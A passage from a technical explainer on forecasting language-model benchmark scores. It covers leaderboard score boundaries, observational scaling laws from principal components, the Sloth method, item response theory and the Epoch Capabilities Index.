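After the leaderboard closed, Zhang and colleagues ran the same six benchmarks on more open models, mostly released between then and the end of 2025. Their dataset, Proteus-2k, has about 2,450 entries on Hugging Face and includes new families such as Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. On most benchmarks, even the best of the added models stayed below the old boundary. The main exceptions were again on MATH Level 5, where the boundary rose mostly at high compute and hardly at all for small models.

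This test covers a longer period than the three quarterly ones, but it includes few large models. Zhang and colleagues list base models for 1,346 of the additions, and the largest one they name has 34 billion parameters.

### Why the mathematics boundary kept rising

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how the boundary for a model with 13 billion parameters changed between the earliest and latest models in their combined data.

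| Benchmark | Earliest models | Latest models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% |

By the end, a 13-billion-parameter model could nearly reach the maximum score on MATH Level 5, which left larger models little room to do better. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, larger models kept a clear advantage.

The rise from 3% to 94% overstates how much methods alone improved, because part of it comes from extra compute. The estimate holds the number of parameters fixed but not the amount of training text. Training LLaMA 13B in 2023 took 7.8 × 10²² FLOP. Training a model of the same size on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Llama 3 used, would take 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 15 times as much.

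However, the MATH boundary also rose between periods in the quarterly tests, which compare models by compute. Two likely reasons are better post-training and a change in base models. Models built on Qwen2.5 first appeared in large numbers in the last quarter of 2024, and models built on Microsoft's Phi-4 in early 2025. If the newer base models learned more mathematics from the same compute, the boundary would rise even if post-training stayed the same. Leaked questions could also raise it. Zhang and colleagues found no clear sign of leaks in a separate check on AIME 2025, but that check didn't cover MATH Level 5.

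The leaderboard's scoring method may explain why the other boundaries were so stable. On MATH and IFEval, a model had to write out its answer. On the other four benchmarks, the leaderboard compared the probabilities the model gave to the listed options. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* describes this second method as standard for testing pretrained models, some of which can't reliably answer in a clean format, while written answers have been standard for post-trained models since about 2024.

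This leaderboard scores GPQA by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the answer options, so the model can't work through a problem before answering. Post-training that teaches step-by-step reasoning may therefore do little for its score here, even if it helps a lot when the model can write. The stable GPQA boundary is good evidence about this way of running the test, but it might have moved if the models had written out their answers. According to Kearns, the leaderboard's creators closed it because its six benchmarks didn't assess the reasoning and agentic abilities in which newer models were improving.

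A moving boundary needs regular refitting, but this doesn't require testing every new model. Zhang and colleagues developed a procedure for choosing which models to test, assuming that the compute needed for a test is proportional to the model's size. It favours models that would most reduce the uncertainty of the boundary relative to their size, and spreads them across the range of training compute. Testing about 20% of the models, weighted by size, gave nearly the same boundaries as testing all of them. For GPQA and MuSR, 5% was enough.

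### Using the attainable scores at 10²⁴ FLOP

The boundary is most useful when compared with the median, the score that half of the models exceed. The table gives both at 10²⁴ FLOP, estimated from all the leaderboard models with known compute. The medians come from fitting the same kind of curve with $\tau$ set to 0.5.

| Benchmark | Median | Boundary | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 20.6% | 53.9% | 33.3 |
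| IFEval | 53.8% | 82.8% | 29.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 40.8% | 56.3% | 15.5 |
| BBH | 55.1% | 70.0% | 14.9 |
| MuSR | 42.0% | 53.5% | 11.5 |
| GPQA | 31.5% | 42.4% | 10.9 |

Suppose a team plans to train a model with 10 billion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens, which takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. Its product needs at least 75% on IFEval and 60% on MMLU-Pro. The IFEval target is 21 points above the median but below the boundary, so it is realistic if the team is good at post-training. The MMLU-Pro target is above the boundary, and better post-training probably won't close the gap because base models already score near the boundary on that test. The team should plan for more compute, find better pretraining data or lower its MMLU-Pro target.

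If the team also cares about MATH Level 5, it should treat the 54% figure as out of date. The estimate for the latest 13-billion-parameter models is 94%. Some of those models may have used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough that a current team should expect to beat 54%.

The boundary also depends on who submits models to the leaderboard. Suppose 100 skilled teams and 900 careless ones each submit a model trained with the same compute, and every skilled team outscores every careless one. The top 2% is then 20 models, all from skilled teams, so one skilled team in five scores above the boundary. If only the skilled teams had submitted, one in fifty would score above it, and the boundary would be higher even though the attainable score would be the same. The published figures may therefore be too pessimistic for a strong laboratory.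 They could be too optimistic on a benchmark where many of the top models were trained on the questions.

These figures don't forecast any one model's score. A model that scores 60% on MATH Level 5 doesn't refute a boundary of 54%, since about 2 models in 100 should score above the boundary. To forecast one model's score, a forecaster can change $\tau$ to fit other percentiles and report, for example, the range from the 10th to the 90th. The developer's record can narrow this range. If the developer's last few models all scored near the 90th percentile for their compute, the median is probably too low a forecast for its next one.

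## Building an observational scaling law from existing models

BLOOM and Qwen1.5-14B used about the same training compute, but Qwen1.5-14B scores more than twice as high on MMLU. A curve based on compute would predict nearly the same score for both models on any other test, even though we would expect Qwen1.5-14B to do better given its higher MMLU score. The observational scaling law of Ruan and colleagues condenses a model's scores on standard benchmarks into a few numbers and uses those numbers, instead of compute, to predict its score on a harder test.

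### The three relations

The method assumes that a short list of capabilities, $S_m$, accounts for nearly all of model $m$'s benchmark scores. The list has three numbers in most of the experiments. A score on a simple benchmark $i$ is a weighted sum of them:

$$B_{i,m} \approx \gamma_i^{\top} S_m$$

Within a model family $f$, each capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

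$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

The score $Y_m$ on the harder target test is a sigmoid of the capabilities, so its logit is linear in them:

$$\text{logit}(Y_m) \approx \beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha$$

Only the relation with compute depends on the model family. Substituting it into the last formula gives each family a line with its own slope and intercept, which is the compute curve from the earlier section. Because $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are the same for every family, a forecaster can estimate them from dozens of models instead of three to five. A model with known benchmark scores can be included even if its compute is unknown, as with GPT-4, whose compute OpenAI has not published.

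An observational scaling law relies on the strong assumption that two models with the same capabilities will get the same target score, regardless of who trained them or how. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that leaked benchmark questions would break this assumption.

### Extracting the components

The capabilities are calculated from benchmark scores using principal component analysis. The first component, PC-1, is the weighted combination of scores that varies most from model to model. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The example below applies this technique to five models and three benchmarks, using scores from Ruan and colleagues.

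| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval | PC-1 | PC-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 25.6% | 70.3% | 11.6% | −33 | +4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.8% | 77.7% | 12.8% | −16 | −7 |
| Llama-2-70B | 69.8% | 87.3% | 29.9% | +16 | −11 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 69.4% | 81.1% | 39.6% | +20 | −1 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 55.0% | 75.8% | 47.6% | +13 | +15 |

After subtracting each benchmark's average, the analysis gives

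$$\text{PC-1} = 0.77\,(\text{MMLU}-52.7) + 0.20\,(\text{HellaSwag}-78.4) + 0.60\,(\text{HumanEval}-28.3).$$

All three weights are positive, so PC-1 is a kind of overall score. It accounts for 84% of the variance in the table. HellaSwag gets a small weight mainly because its scores vary less than the others. Ruan and colleagues also leave the scores unscaled, so their components give more weight to benchmarks on which models differ widely.

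PC-2 accounts for nearly all the rest. It has a weight of +0.77 on HumanEval, −0.49 on MMLU and −0.40 on HellaSwag, so it measures how high a model's programming score is relative to its other scores. CodeLlama-34B has the highest value, as expected from its extra training on code. PC-1 alone implies scores of 36% on HumanEval and 63% on MMLU for this model. Adding PC-2 changes these to 47% and 55%, almost exactly the actual scores.

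The full dataset contains 77 base models from 21 families and eight benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks are in the table. The other five are ARC Challenge, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and two tests of what a pronoun refers to, Winogrande (English) and XWinograd (several languages). PC-1 explains nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three components together explain about 97%. Here PC-2 emphasises mathematics and programming, and PC-3 mostly reflects programming.

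Later data look similar. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that the first component explains 79.4% of the variance in a recent set of frontier models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single dimension approximates scores on its 39 benchmarks well.

A high share of variance doesn't guarantee good forecasts, because a target test may depend on a skill that the chosen benchmarks barely measure.

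### The algorithm

1. Divide the models into a training set and a test set. The standard version fits to the 47 models with at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and tests on the other 30.
2. Fill in missing scores, which make up less than 1% of the table. Start with the benchmark's average, extract PC-1, replace the guess with the score that PC-1 implies, and repeat until the value settles.
3. Extract the three components from the training models only, then apply the same weights to the test models.
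4. Fit the sigmoid from the components to the target score.
5. Convert the result into the compute a Llama 2 model would need for the same capability.

The last step doesn't change any forecast, but it makes the scale easier to read. Let $P_m = \beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha$ be the logit that the formula predicts for model $m$. Among the Llama 2 models, $P$ follows a line in the logarithm of compute, $P = w\log C + b$. Solving for compute gives the Llama-2-equivalent compute of any model:

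$$\log \bar{C}_m = \frac{P_m - b}{w}$$

Ruan and colleagues published the fitted formulas, including one that predicts GSM8K scores when the model reasons step by step before answering. The logit of the forecast is the weighted sum of the model's scores, written as fractions, minus 4.77. The weights are listed below.

| Benchmark | Weight |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 5.03 |
| HumanEval | 2.58 |
| ARC Challenge | 2.04 |
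| TruthfulQA | 1.75 |
| Winogrande | 0.96 |
| HellaSwag | −0.10 |
| XWinograd | −2.39 |

In terms of compute, the same logit is $2.04\log_{10}(\bar{C}/10^{21}) - 5.53$. The next table applies these formulas to three of the larger models.

| Model | Actual compute (10²³ FLOP) | Llama-2-equivalent compute (10²³ FLOP) | Forecast for GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 3.9 | 0.4 | 9% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 3.4 | 9.8 | 64% |
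| Llama-2-70B | 8.4 | 8.2 | 60% |

By this measure, BLOOM used its compute about a tenth as efficiently as Llama 2 would have, and Qwen1.5-14B used its compute almost three times as efficiently. Components predict better than compute when the models come from many families, mainly because the benchmark scores already reflect data quality, training method and all other differences between developers with the same compute budget.

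A model's equivalent compute depends on the target test. CodeLlama-34B used 5.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The formulas put its equivalent compute at 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP for GSM8K but at 1.2 × 10²⁴ for two-digit multiplication, where programming ability has more weight.

Pimpale and colleagues checked the advantage over compute on newer data. In their backtest on 38 models, PC-1 alone predicted benchmark scores with an RMSE of 0.068, a third lower than the 0.102 for compute. They computed PC-1 without the benchmark they were predicting, so that its scores weren't used to predict themselves.

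The advantage is smaller when the target is an average over many varied tasks. Ruan and colleagues found that compute alone gave reasonable forecasts on BIG-Bench Hard, though the components fitted more closely. Compute may have worked reasonably well there because averaging over the tasks removed much of the noise.

### Tasks that seemed to appear suddenly

Jason Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that some abilities are "emergent", meaning that small models lack them and large ones suddenly have them, so they can't be predicted from small models. Ruan and colleagues tested their method on four tasks that had been described as emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication.

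They fitted the Persian and unscrambling curves to the usual smaller models. Many of those models could already do arithmetic almost perfectly, which would have made the arithmetic forecasts trivial. So for the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the compute cut-off to about 2 × 10²² FLOP, a quarter of the usual value, and removed GSM8K from the benchmarks.

On all four tasks, the scores followed a smooth sigmoid when plotted against the components, and the curves predicted the stronger models' scores much better than compute did. In several cases, the models used for fitting scored only slightly above chance.

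The fitted slopes help explain why these abilities looked sudden. For three-digit subtraction, the curve rises by 5.5 logits for every tenfold increase in Llama-2-equivalent compute, so accuracy goes from 10% to 90% with only about a sixfold increase. If a developer's successive models differ tenfold in compute, one could easily fail almost every problem and the next solve almost all of them. Dozens of models from other families fall between those two. On the Persian questions, the same rise in accuracy takes nearly an 80-fold increase in compute.

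The result doesn't depend much on where the cut-off falls. Ruan and colleagues varied the test set from 60% of the models down to 5%, sorting the models by compute in one version and by accuracy on the task in another. Predictions from three components had much lower overall error than predictions from compute or model size in seven of eight comparisons. Fitting compute curves to a single model family gave erratic results. Qwen1.5 and OPT, Meta's 2022 model family, each gave an accurate extrapolation on one task and a poor one on another.

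The method did less well on transliteration into the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the forecast curve missed the actual trend. Ruan and colleagues suggest that their benchmarks don't cover this skill. The method still gave better forecasts on this task than compute did.

The subtraction formula also warrants caution because it depends heavily on PC-3, which explains only a small part of the differences between models. The resulting weight on XWinograd, a test of pronouns, is 34.27. One extra percentage point on that test, with all other scores unchanged, would raise the subtraction forecast from 50% to about 58%, even though pronouns presumably have little to do with subtraction. Because the benchmarks are strongly correlated, very different weights can fit the data similarly well, and noise in one score can greatly change an individual forecast.

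### Agents and step-by-step reasoning

The agent tests use AgentBench and AgentBoard, collections of tasks in which a model has to act over many rounds. Ruan and colleagues gathered standard benchmark scores for 27 instruction-tuned models that had results on at least one of them. The compute of the proprietary models is unknown, so they split the models by agent score and put the top 10% on each benchmark in the test set. The test set contained GPT-4 and Claude 2 for AgentBench, and only GPT-4 for AgentBoard.

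The forecasts were accurate even though the models used for fitting scored more than 10 points lower. But the test covered only one or two models, and GPT-4 was likely to score highest anyway because it led on ordinary benchmarks. In a harder test that held out a fifth of the AgentBench models, the forecasts were somewhat too low. The proprietary models' scores on most standard benchmarks also came from their developers, who may have used different test set-ups.

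HumanEval has the largest weight in both agent formulas. Ruan and colleagues conclude that programming ability matters greatly for agents. This is plausible, but as the subtraction example shows, these weights are weak evidence about causes.

A forecaster can predict whether a new prompting technique will help larger models more than small ones by fitting one curve to scores with the technique and another to scores without it. Ruan and colleagues did this on GSM8K for chain-of-thought prompting, which shows the model eight worked examples so that it reasons step by step. They also tested self-consistency, which samples five such answers and takes the most common result. The table shows the scores their published formulas predict.

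| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 17% |
| Chain of thought | 16% | 60% |
| Chain of thought with self-consistency | 17% | 66% |

Chain of thought adds 10 points for the smaller model and 43 for the larger one, while self-consistency adds only a few more points for either. Ruan and colleagues report that the curves predicted the larger models' scores accurately with and without the techniques, and that forecasts from compute were less reliable. Their preregistered forecasts for later models were also good overall, though the direct-answer ones were somewhat off.

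### Replacing 47 models with 12

The standard benchmark scores are mostly public, but a forecaster still has to run the target test on every model used for fitting. That can be expensive for an agent benchmark or a technique that samples many answers.

A few well-chosen models can fix the curve almost as well as the full set. Ruan and colleagues choose the subset $\mathcal{M}$ that minimises

$$\text{Tr}\left(S^{\top}S\,(S_{\mathcal{M}}^{\top}S_{\mathcal{M}})^{-1}\right),$$

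where $S$ contains the components of all the models and $S_{\mathcal{M}}$ those of the chosen ones. For a linear regression, this quantity is proportional to the expected squared error, averaged over all the models, that comes from fitting to the subset. It favours models that are far apart. With a single component, four models at −2, −2, 2 and 2 give a quarter of the expected squared error of four models at −1, −1, 1 and 1, because models that are further apart determine the slope more precisely. With three components, the subset also needs specialised models, such as ones trained for programming.

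The calculation doesn't use the target scores, so the forecaster can choose the models before running the new test. Ruan and colleagues searched through every combination of whole families that fitted the budget and always included Llama 2. For a budget of 12 models, they recommend:

- Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters
- Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion
- DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3, 6.7 and 33 billion
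- Falcon with 1, 7, 40 and 180 billion

A test of this approach repeated the GSM8K forecasts using 12 models selected from the 47 training models. The resulting curves captured nearly the same trends as those fitted to all 47, and adding models beyond about eight changed little. Randomly chosen models gave much worse forecasts, even in larger numbers. The test covered only GSM8K with its three ways of answering, so a target that depends on an unusual skill may need more models or different ones.

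### Forecasting a model that nobody has tested

All of these tests predict some of a model's scores from its other scores. The AgentBench forecast for GPT-4, for instance, estimates how well a model that scores 86% on MMLU and 87% on HumanEval should do as an agent. This is useful when the target benchmark is new or expensive, but it requires a finished model, which is why Maia Polo and colleagues consider the method less applicable in practice.

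Forecasting a planned model's scores requires predicting its components first. If the model belongs to an existing family, they can be predicted from compute using the relation fitted to that family. The GSM8K formula predicts that a Llama 2 model with ten times the compute of Llama-2-70B would score 92% with chain of thought. This forecast extrapolates a line fitted to three models and assumes that Meta would not have changed its training recipe. Pimpale and colleagues warn that a fixed family relation ignores improvements in training methods and would therefore underestimate future models.

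Compute also predicts some components better than others. Within model families, Ruan and colleagues found that a straight line in log compute accounted for more than 90% of the variation in PC-1, but PC-2 and PC-3 followed compute less closely. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on the six benchmarks of the later Open LLM Leaderboard. The boundary for PC-1 rose clearly with compute, while the boundaries for PC-2 and PC-3 were almost flat. Compute may therefore predict a planned model's general level reasonably well but its specialities poorly, which is a problem for targets like three-digit subtraction.

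A forecaster who has no existing model family to extend can use a trend across the leading models. Pimpale and colleagues fitted a straight line to the best models' PC-1 against compute or release date, then used a sigmoid to convert PC-1 into a benchmark score. The table gives the backtested errors of the complete forecasts.

| Starting point | Direct forecast (RMSE) | Forecast through PC-1 (RMSE) |
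|---|---|---|
| Compute | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| Release date | 0.125 | 0.082 |

Going through PC-1 helped in both cases, but more with release dates. One likely reason is that the sigmoid step can use all the models, not only the few leading ones. The errors are measured only on leading models, and there are so few of these that the difference between 0.105 and 0.119 could easily be chance. A typical error of 8 points is still larger than the 6.8 points for forecasts that start from a model's measured PC-1, though the 6.8 figure covers all models.

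### Sloth: one small model instead of a full family

Sloth, the method of Maia Polo and colleagues, is for a developer who has tested one small model and wants to forecast a larger one before training it. It assumes that families improve with scale in the same way but start from different levels. For family $i$ and skill $k$,

$$\theta_{ik} = \alpha_{ik} + \beta_{k1}\log N + \beta_{k2}\log D + \beta_{k3}\log N\log D.$$

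$N$ and $D$ are again parameters and training tokens. The product term allows extra data to help large models more than small ones, or the reverse. Only the intercept $\alpha_{ik}$ depends on the family. The skills then determine the score on each benchmark $j$:

$$A_{ij} = \gamma_j + (1-\gamma_j)\,\sigma_j\!\left(\lambda_j^{\top}\theta_i + b_j\right)$$

Here $\gamma_j$ is the floor, $\lambda_j$ measures how much the benchmark depends on each skill, and $\sigma_j$ is either an ordinary sigmoid or a more flexible rising curve learned from the data. Sloth estimates the skills and their relation to scale together, whereas Ruan and colleagues extract the components first.

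With three skills, there are only three intercepts to estimate from a single tested model, and its scores on a dozen benchmarks are usually enough. For 30 families and 12 benchmarks, the version with ordinary sigmoids has 159 parameters, while compute curves with a separate intercept for every family and benchmark would have 396.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested Sloth by leaving out all but the smallest model of one family at a time and predicting the larger models' scores. The table gives average errors in percentage points for three families on the first Open LLM Leaderboard, which has six benchmarks. The methods in the last two columns use three components or skills.

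| Family | Compute, same curve for all | Compute, separate intercepts | Components predicted from compute | Sloth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 10.5 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| Yi-1.5 | 11.0 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Falcon | 9.1 | 9.1 | 11.2 | 6.8 |

Including one small model from the family greatly improves predictions for Llama 3 and Yi-1.5, whichever method is used. Most of the gain seems to come from knowing the family's level, since the simple compute curve with separate intercepts does better than Sloth on Llama 3 and nearly as well on Yi-1.5. A separate intercept doesn't help the compute curve for Falcon. This fits the earlier finding that Falcon gained unusually little from extra compute, which a shared slope cannot capture. Sloth also has a shared slope, and its Falcon prediction is still off by almost 7 points.

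The column for predicted components tests a modified version of Ruan and colleagues' method. This version uses straight lines instead of a sigmoid to convert components back into scores, and Maia Polo and colleagues found that it often underestimated larger models. In another experiment, they gave each method the two smallest models of a family and let the modified version fit a separate slope. Two small models are too little evidence for a slope, and the modified version's average error reached 44 points for one family, compared with 5 for Sloth.

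Sloth can also supply the missing step in an observational forecast by predicting a model's skills without any of its benchmark scores. Maia Polo and colleagues did this for Llama-3-70B, then converted the predicted skills into a HumanEval score with a curve fitted to other models. They describe the accuracy as decent. Sloth and the principal components had similar errors when both used the model's actual benchmark scores.

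Sloth's recommendations for training are less convincing. For a budget of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, it recommends 31 billion parameters and 0.18 trillion tokens for reasoning, but 0.37 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens for knowledge. These token counts are at opposite ends of the range that the method was allowed to consider. The released models in the data differ in many ways besides size and amount of text, and Sloth's estimates of the effects of scale can include the effects of those differences. Forecasting the scores of a larger model trained like its predecessors is therefore much safer than using Sloth to decide how to train a very different one.

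## Choosing between one capability score and several

Forecasters usually predict an untested model's general capability first and then convert that into a benchmark score. The observational scaling law measures capability with principal components, but other measures can replace them. Researchers disagree about whether a single number is enough to measure capability.

### Principal components and Elo ratings

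Pimpale and colleagues wanted a measure that was easy to compute and predicted a wide range of benchmarks, and they considered PC-1 and Elo ratings. PC-1 needs only a table of existing scores, but it stops rising once the best models are near the maximum score on every benchmark in the table. Adding harder benchmarks solves this only if someone also tests the older models on them, because principal component analysis needs a nearly complete table. Ruan and colleagues had such a table, but the scores that Ho and colleagues collected would fill only about a fifth of their table.

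Keeping several components preserves information about what each model is unusually good or bad at. But for a planned model, the forecaster has to predict every component, and compute predicts only the first well.

Elo ratings come from chess. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users compare two models' answers and pick the better one, and the site turns these votes into ratings. The gap between two ratings gives the chance that model A's answer beats model B's:

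$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

An Elo lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. Ratings have no upper limit, so they don't saturate. But they have meaning only relative to the other models in the pool, and the pool changes with every release. Pimpale and colleagues therefore read an Elo-based forecast as an estimate of how good a model would be if it had that rating among today's models.

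Votes are also expensive to collect, and users may prefer an answer for reasons other than its accuracy. Kearns cites evidence that selective reporting of commercial models' results has distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena.

### Item response theory

Item response theory is a statistical method from educational testing that makes it possible to compare students who took different exams. It estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. Ho and colleagues apply the same idea to whole benchmarks:

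$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly the score rises around that point. The formula resembles Elo's, with a benchmark in place of the opponent.

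This allows comparisons between models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models connect them. In the example below, the old model was tested only on an easy benchmark and the new model only on a hard one, but a third model was tested on both. Both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, and the old model's capability is set at 120.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
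|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not tested | 120.0 |
| Middle | 80% | 20% | 133.9 |
| New | not tested | 60% | 151.8 |

The old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 120. The middle model scores 80% on it, a logit of 1.39, which puts the model 13.9 points above that difficulty. Its 20% on the hard benchmark puts it 13.9 points below that benchmark's difficulty, which is therefore 147.7. The new model scores 60% on the hard benchmark, which puts it 4.1 points above the benchmark's difficulty. The formula then gives the missing scores as 96% for the new model on the easy benchmark and 6% for the old model on the hard one.

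The weakness of this example is that the estimates for the hard benchmark and the new model both depend on one connecting model. If the middle model had scored 85% on the easy benchmark through luck, both estimates would be 3.5 points higher. With many connecting models, such errors partly cancel. A real fit also has to estimate the slopes, which requires more overlap than this example has.

Once fitted, the same formula converts a capability forecast into a benchmark score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI consists of abstract puzzles.

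| Capability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 155 | 68% | 88% |
| 160 | 76% | 96% |

If the capability forecast is 155, give or take 5 points, the expected score is between 59% and 76% on WeirdML and between 72% and 96% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI scores rise more steeply with capability, so they separate similar models better but are harder to forecast when capability is uncertain.

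These scores are rescaled, so the forecaster has to convert them back to actual scores using the benchmark's floor and ceiling. For the first version of FrontierMath's main set, which has a ceiling of 57%, a rescaled score of 50% means an actual score of 28.5%.

Individual models' scores also scatter around the curve. Epoch AI assumes that this scatter is largest when the expected score is 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. If the standard deviation were 10 points at 50%, it would be 6 points at 90%. A forecast range should include this scatter as well as the uncertainty about capability.

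### How Epoch AI builds its index

The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes no predicted score. Doubling them all and halving the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. The scale therefore needs two fixed values. Ho and colleagues gave the Winogrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5's capability at 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

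Epoch AI is still adding benchmarks to the index. Its *Included benchmarks* lists 59 and reports index values for 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes results for 32 from external leaderboards, and uses developer-reported scores for the other 14, which are mostly older tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag. It leaves out models released before 2023 because there is too little data on them.

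To get an index value, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% after rescaling. Scores outside that range are less informative about capability. For example, one extra index point raises the expected WeirdML score by 2 percentage points near the middle of the curve, but by less than 0.2 at 98%. If a model qualifies, its index value is based on all its scores, including the extreme ones.

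The current version is Bayesian, so it produces thousands of plausible combinations of capabilities, difficulties and slopes rather than a single best estimate of each. The published index value is the average across these combinations, with a 90% interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The two anchor models have no interval because their values are fixed by definition. Every other model's interval shows how uncertain its position is relative to them.

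The errors in capability, difficulty and slope are strongly correlated, so a forecaster who combines the separate intervals as if they were independent can get the wrong range for a benchmark score. It's better to calculate the score for each plausible combination of the three values and take the range of the results.

Because the fit doesn't use compute, any relation between the index and compute is a finding from the data, not something built into the scale.

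### Weaknesses of the index

Adding harder benchmarks keeps the index from saturating, but the difficulty of the newest benchmarks is the least certain because most models score near zero on them, where the curve is flat. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. If so, it would underestimate future models' scores on the tests that developers most want to forecast.

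Developers can also publish only their good results. Epoch AI acknowledges this and limits the bias by using its own tests and independent leaderboards, which include unflattering results too. Ho and colleagues looked for a related problem by comparing 9 recent benchmarks that leading developers had reported with 10 that they hadn't. Models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which equals two or three months of progress at the frontier. This is weak evidence of bias, because random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large.

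Taking the best score is another source of upward bias. When a model has results at several settings, such as different amounts of reasoning, Epoch AI uses the highest score on each benchmark. This is reasonable for measuring the upper limit of what a model can do, but it favors models tested at more settings. If a model is tested at five equally good settings, and random error in each score has a standard deviation of about 3 points, the highest score will typically be about 3.5 points above the average. A model tested once doesn't have this bias. The index value may also combine results from settings that no user would run together, so it's a poor basis for forecasting the score of a cheap, low-effort version.

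The choice of benchmarks determines what counts as general capability. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its weight, even with the same questions and answers. When they tested robustness by dropping random sets of benchmarks 100 times, the estimated rate of progress at the frontier stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of trials, so the broad trend doesn't depend on a few tests. An individual model's position can be more sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index value despite being very capable in its own field.

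The size of an index point is partly a convention too. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions determine these intervals, as they do for IQ. This hardly matters when converting capability into a benchmark score, because stretching the top of the scale would stretch the benchmark curves with it. But it matters when extending a trend, since a straight line on one scale can be a curve on another.

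### How many dimensions the scores have

A single index can be useful because models that do well on one benchmark usually do better than average on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that both rank the models identically. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

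Correlations like these depend heavily on which models are compared. A 2025 model will outscore a 2019 model on almost any test. Suppose differences in specialisation add a standard deviation of 5 index points to models' scores. If the models span several years and their general level has a standard deviation of 20 points, the general level accounts for 94% of the variance. Among leading models from the same few months, the general level might have a standard deviation of only 5 points, and it would then account for half the variance, even though the models were no more specialised.

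Epoch AI analysed benchmarks released since 2023 and found that the first component captures only about half the variance in the ECI's data. The second component was borderline when compared with components from random data. It gave positive weight to tests of agents and computer use, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness".

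Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the large first component. One underlying ability may improve everything, or developers may improve many separate abilities at the same time because customers want them all. Both would produce similar benchmark data today, but the difference matters for forecasts because under the second explanation, the correlations would weaken if developers stopped investing in some of the abilities. The Claude-like profile is slight evidence for the second explanation.

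Compute is mostly related to the first component. In Zhang and colleagues' Open LLM Leaderboard data, three components explain about 95% of the variance, but only the first clearly rises with compute.

Subject labels are a poor guide to the dimensions of capability. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) tested 29 models on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which has eight subject categories. The categories explained only 3.5% of the variance in the leading components of the answers. A simulation with the same number of models showed that the analysis would have detected clearly distinct subject abilities. But it could have missed small ones, and the models' rankings differed between subjects somewhat more than a single factor predicts.

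#### Whether extra dimensions improve predictions

The number of dimensions also depends on the rule for counting them. According to *One Capability or Many?*, earlier studies found three factors in results from 29 models and eight in results from 60. A factor, like a component, is a hidden quantity behind many scores, but factor analysis excludes the part of each score that is specific to one benchmark. For forecasting, whether extra factors improve predictions matters more than whether they pass a statistical threshold.

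*One Capability or Many?* used both the standard rule for choosing the number of factors and a prediction test in a preregistered analysis of 421 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The standard rule gave only one factor. The prediction test used the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. It predicted each benchmark's scores from the other eleven, using either their average or three factors.

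| Measure used for prediction | Typical error (standard deviations) | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the other benchmarks | 0.474 | 77% |
| Three factors | 0.433 | 81% |

The table covers the four benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use, the study's main subject. The factors also gave better predictions on seven of the other eight benchmarks. The improvement is statistically clear but small. If models' scores on a benchmark had a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical error would fall from 7.1 points to 6.5.

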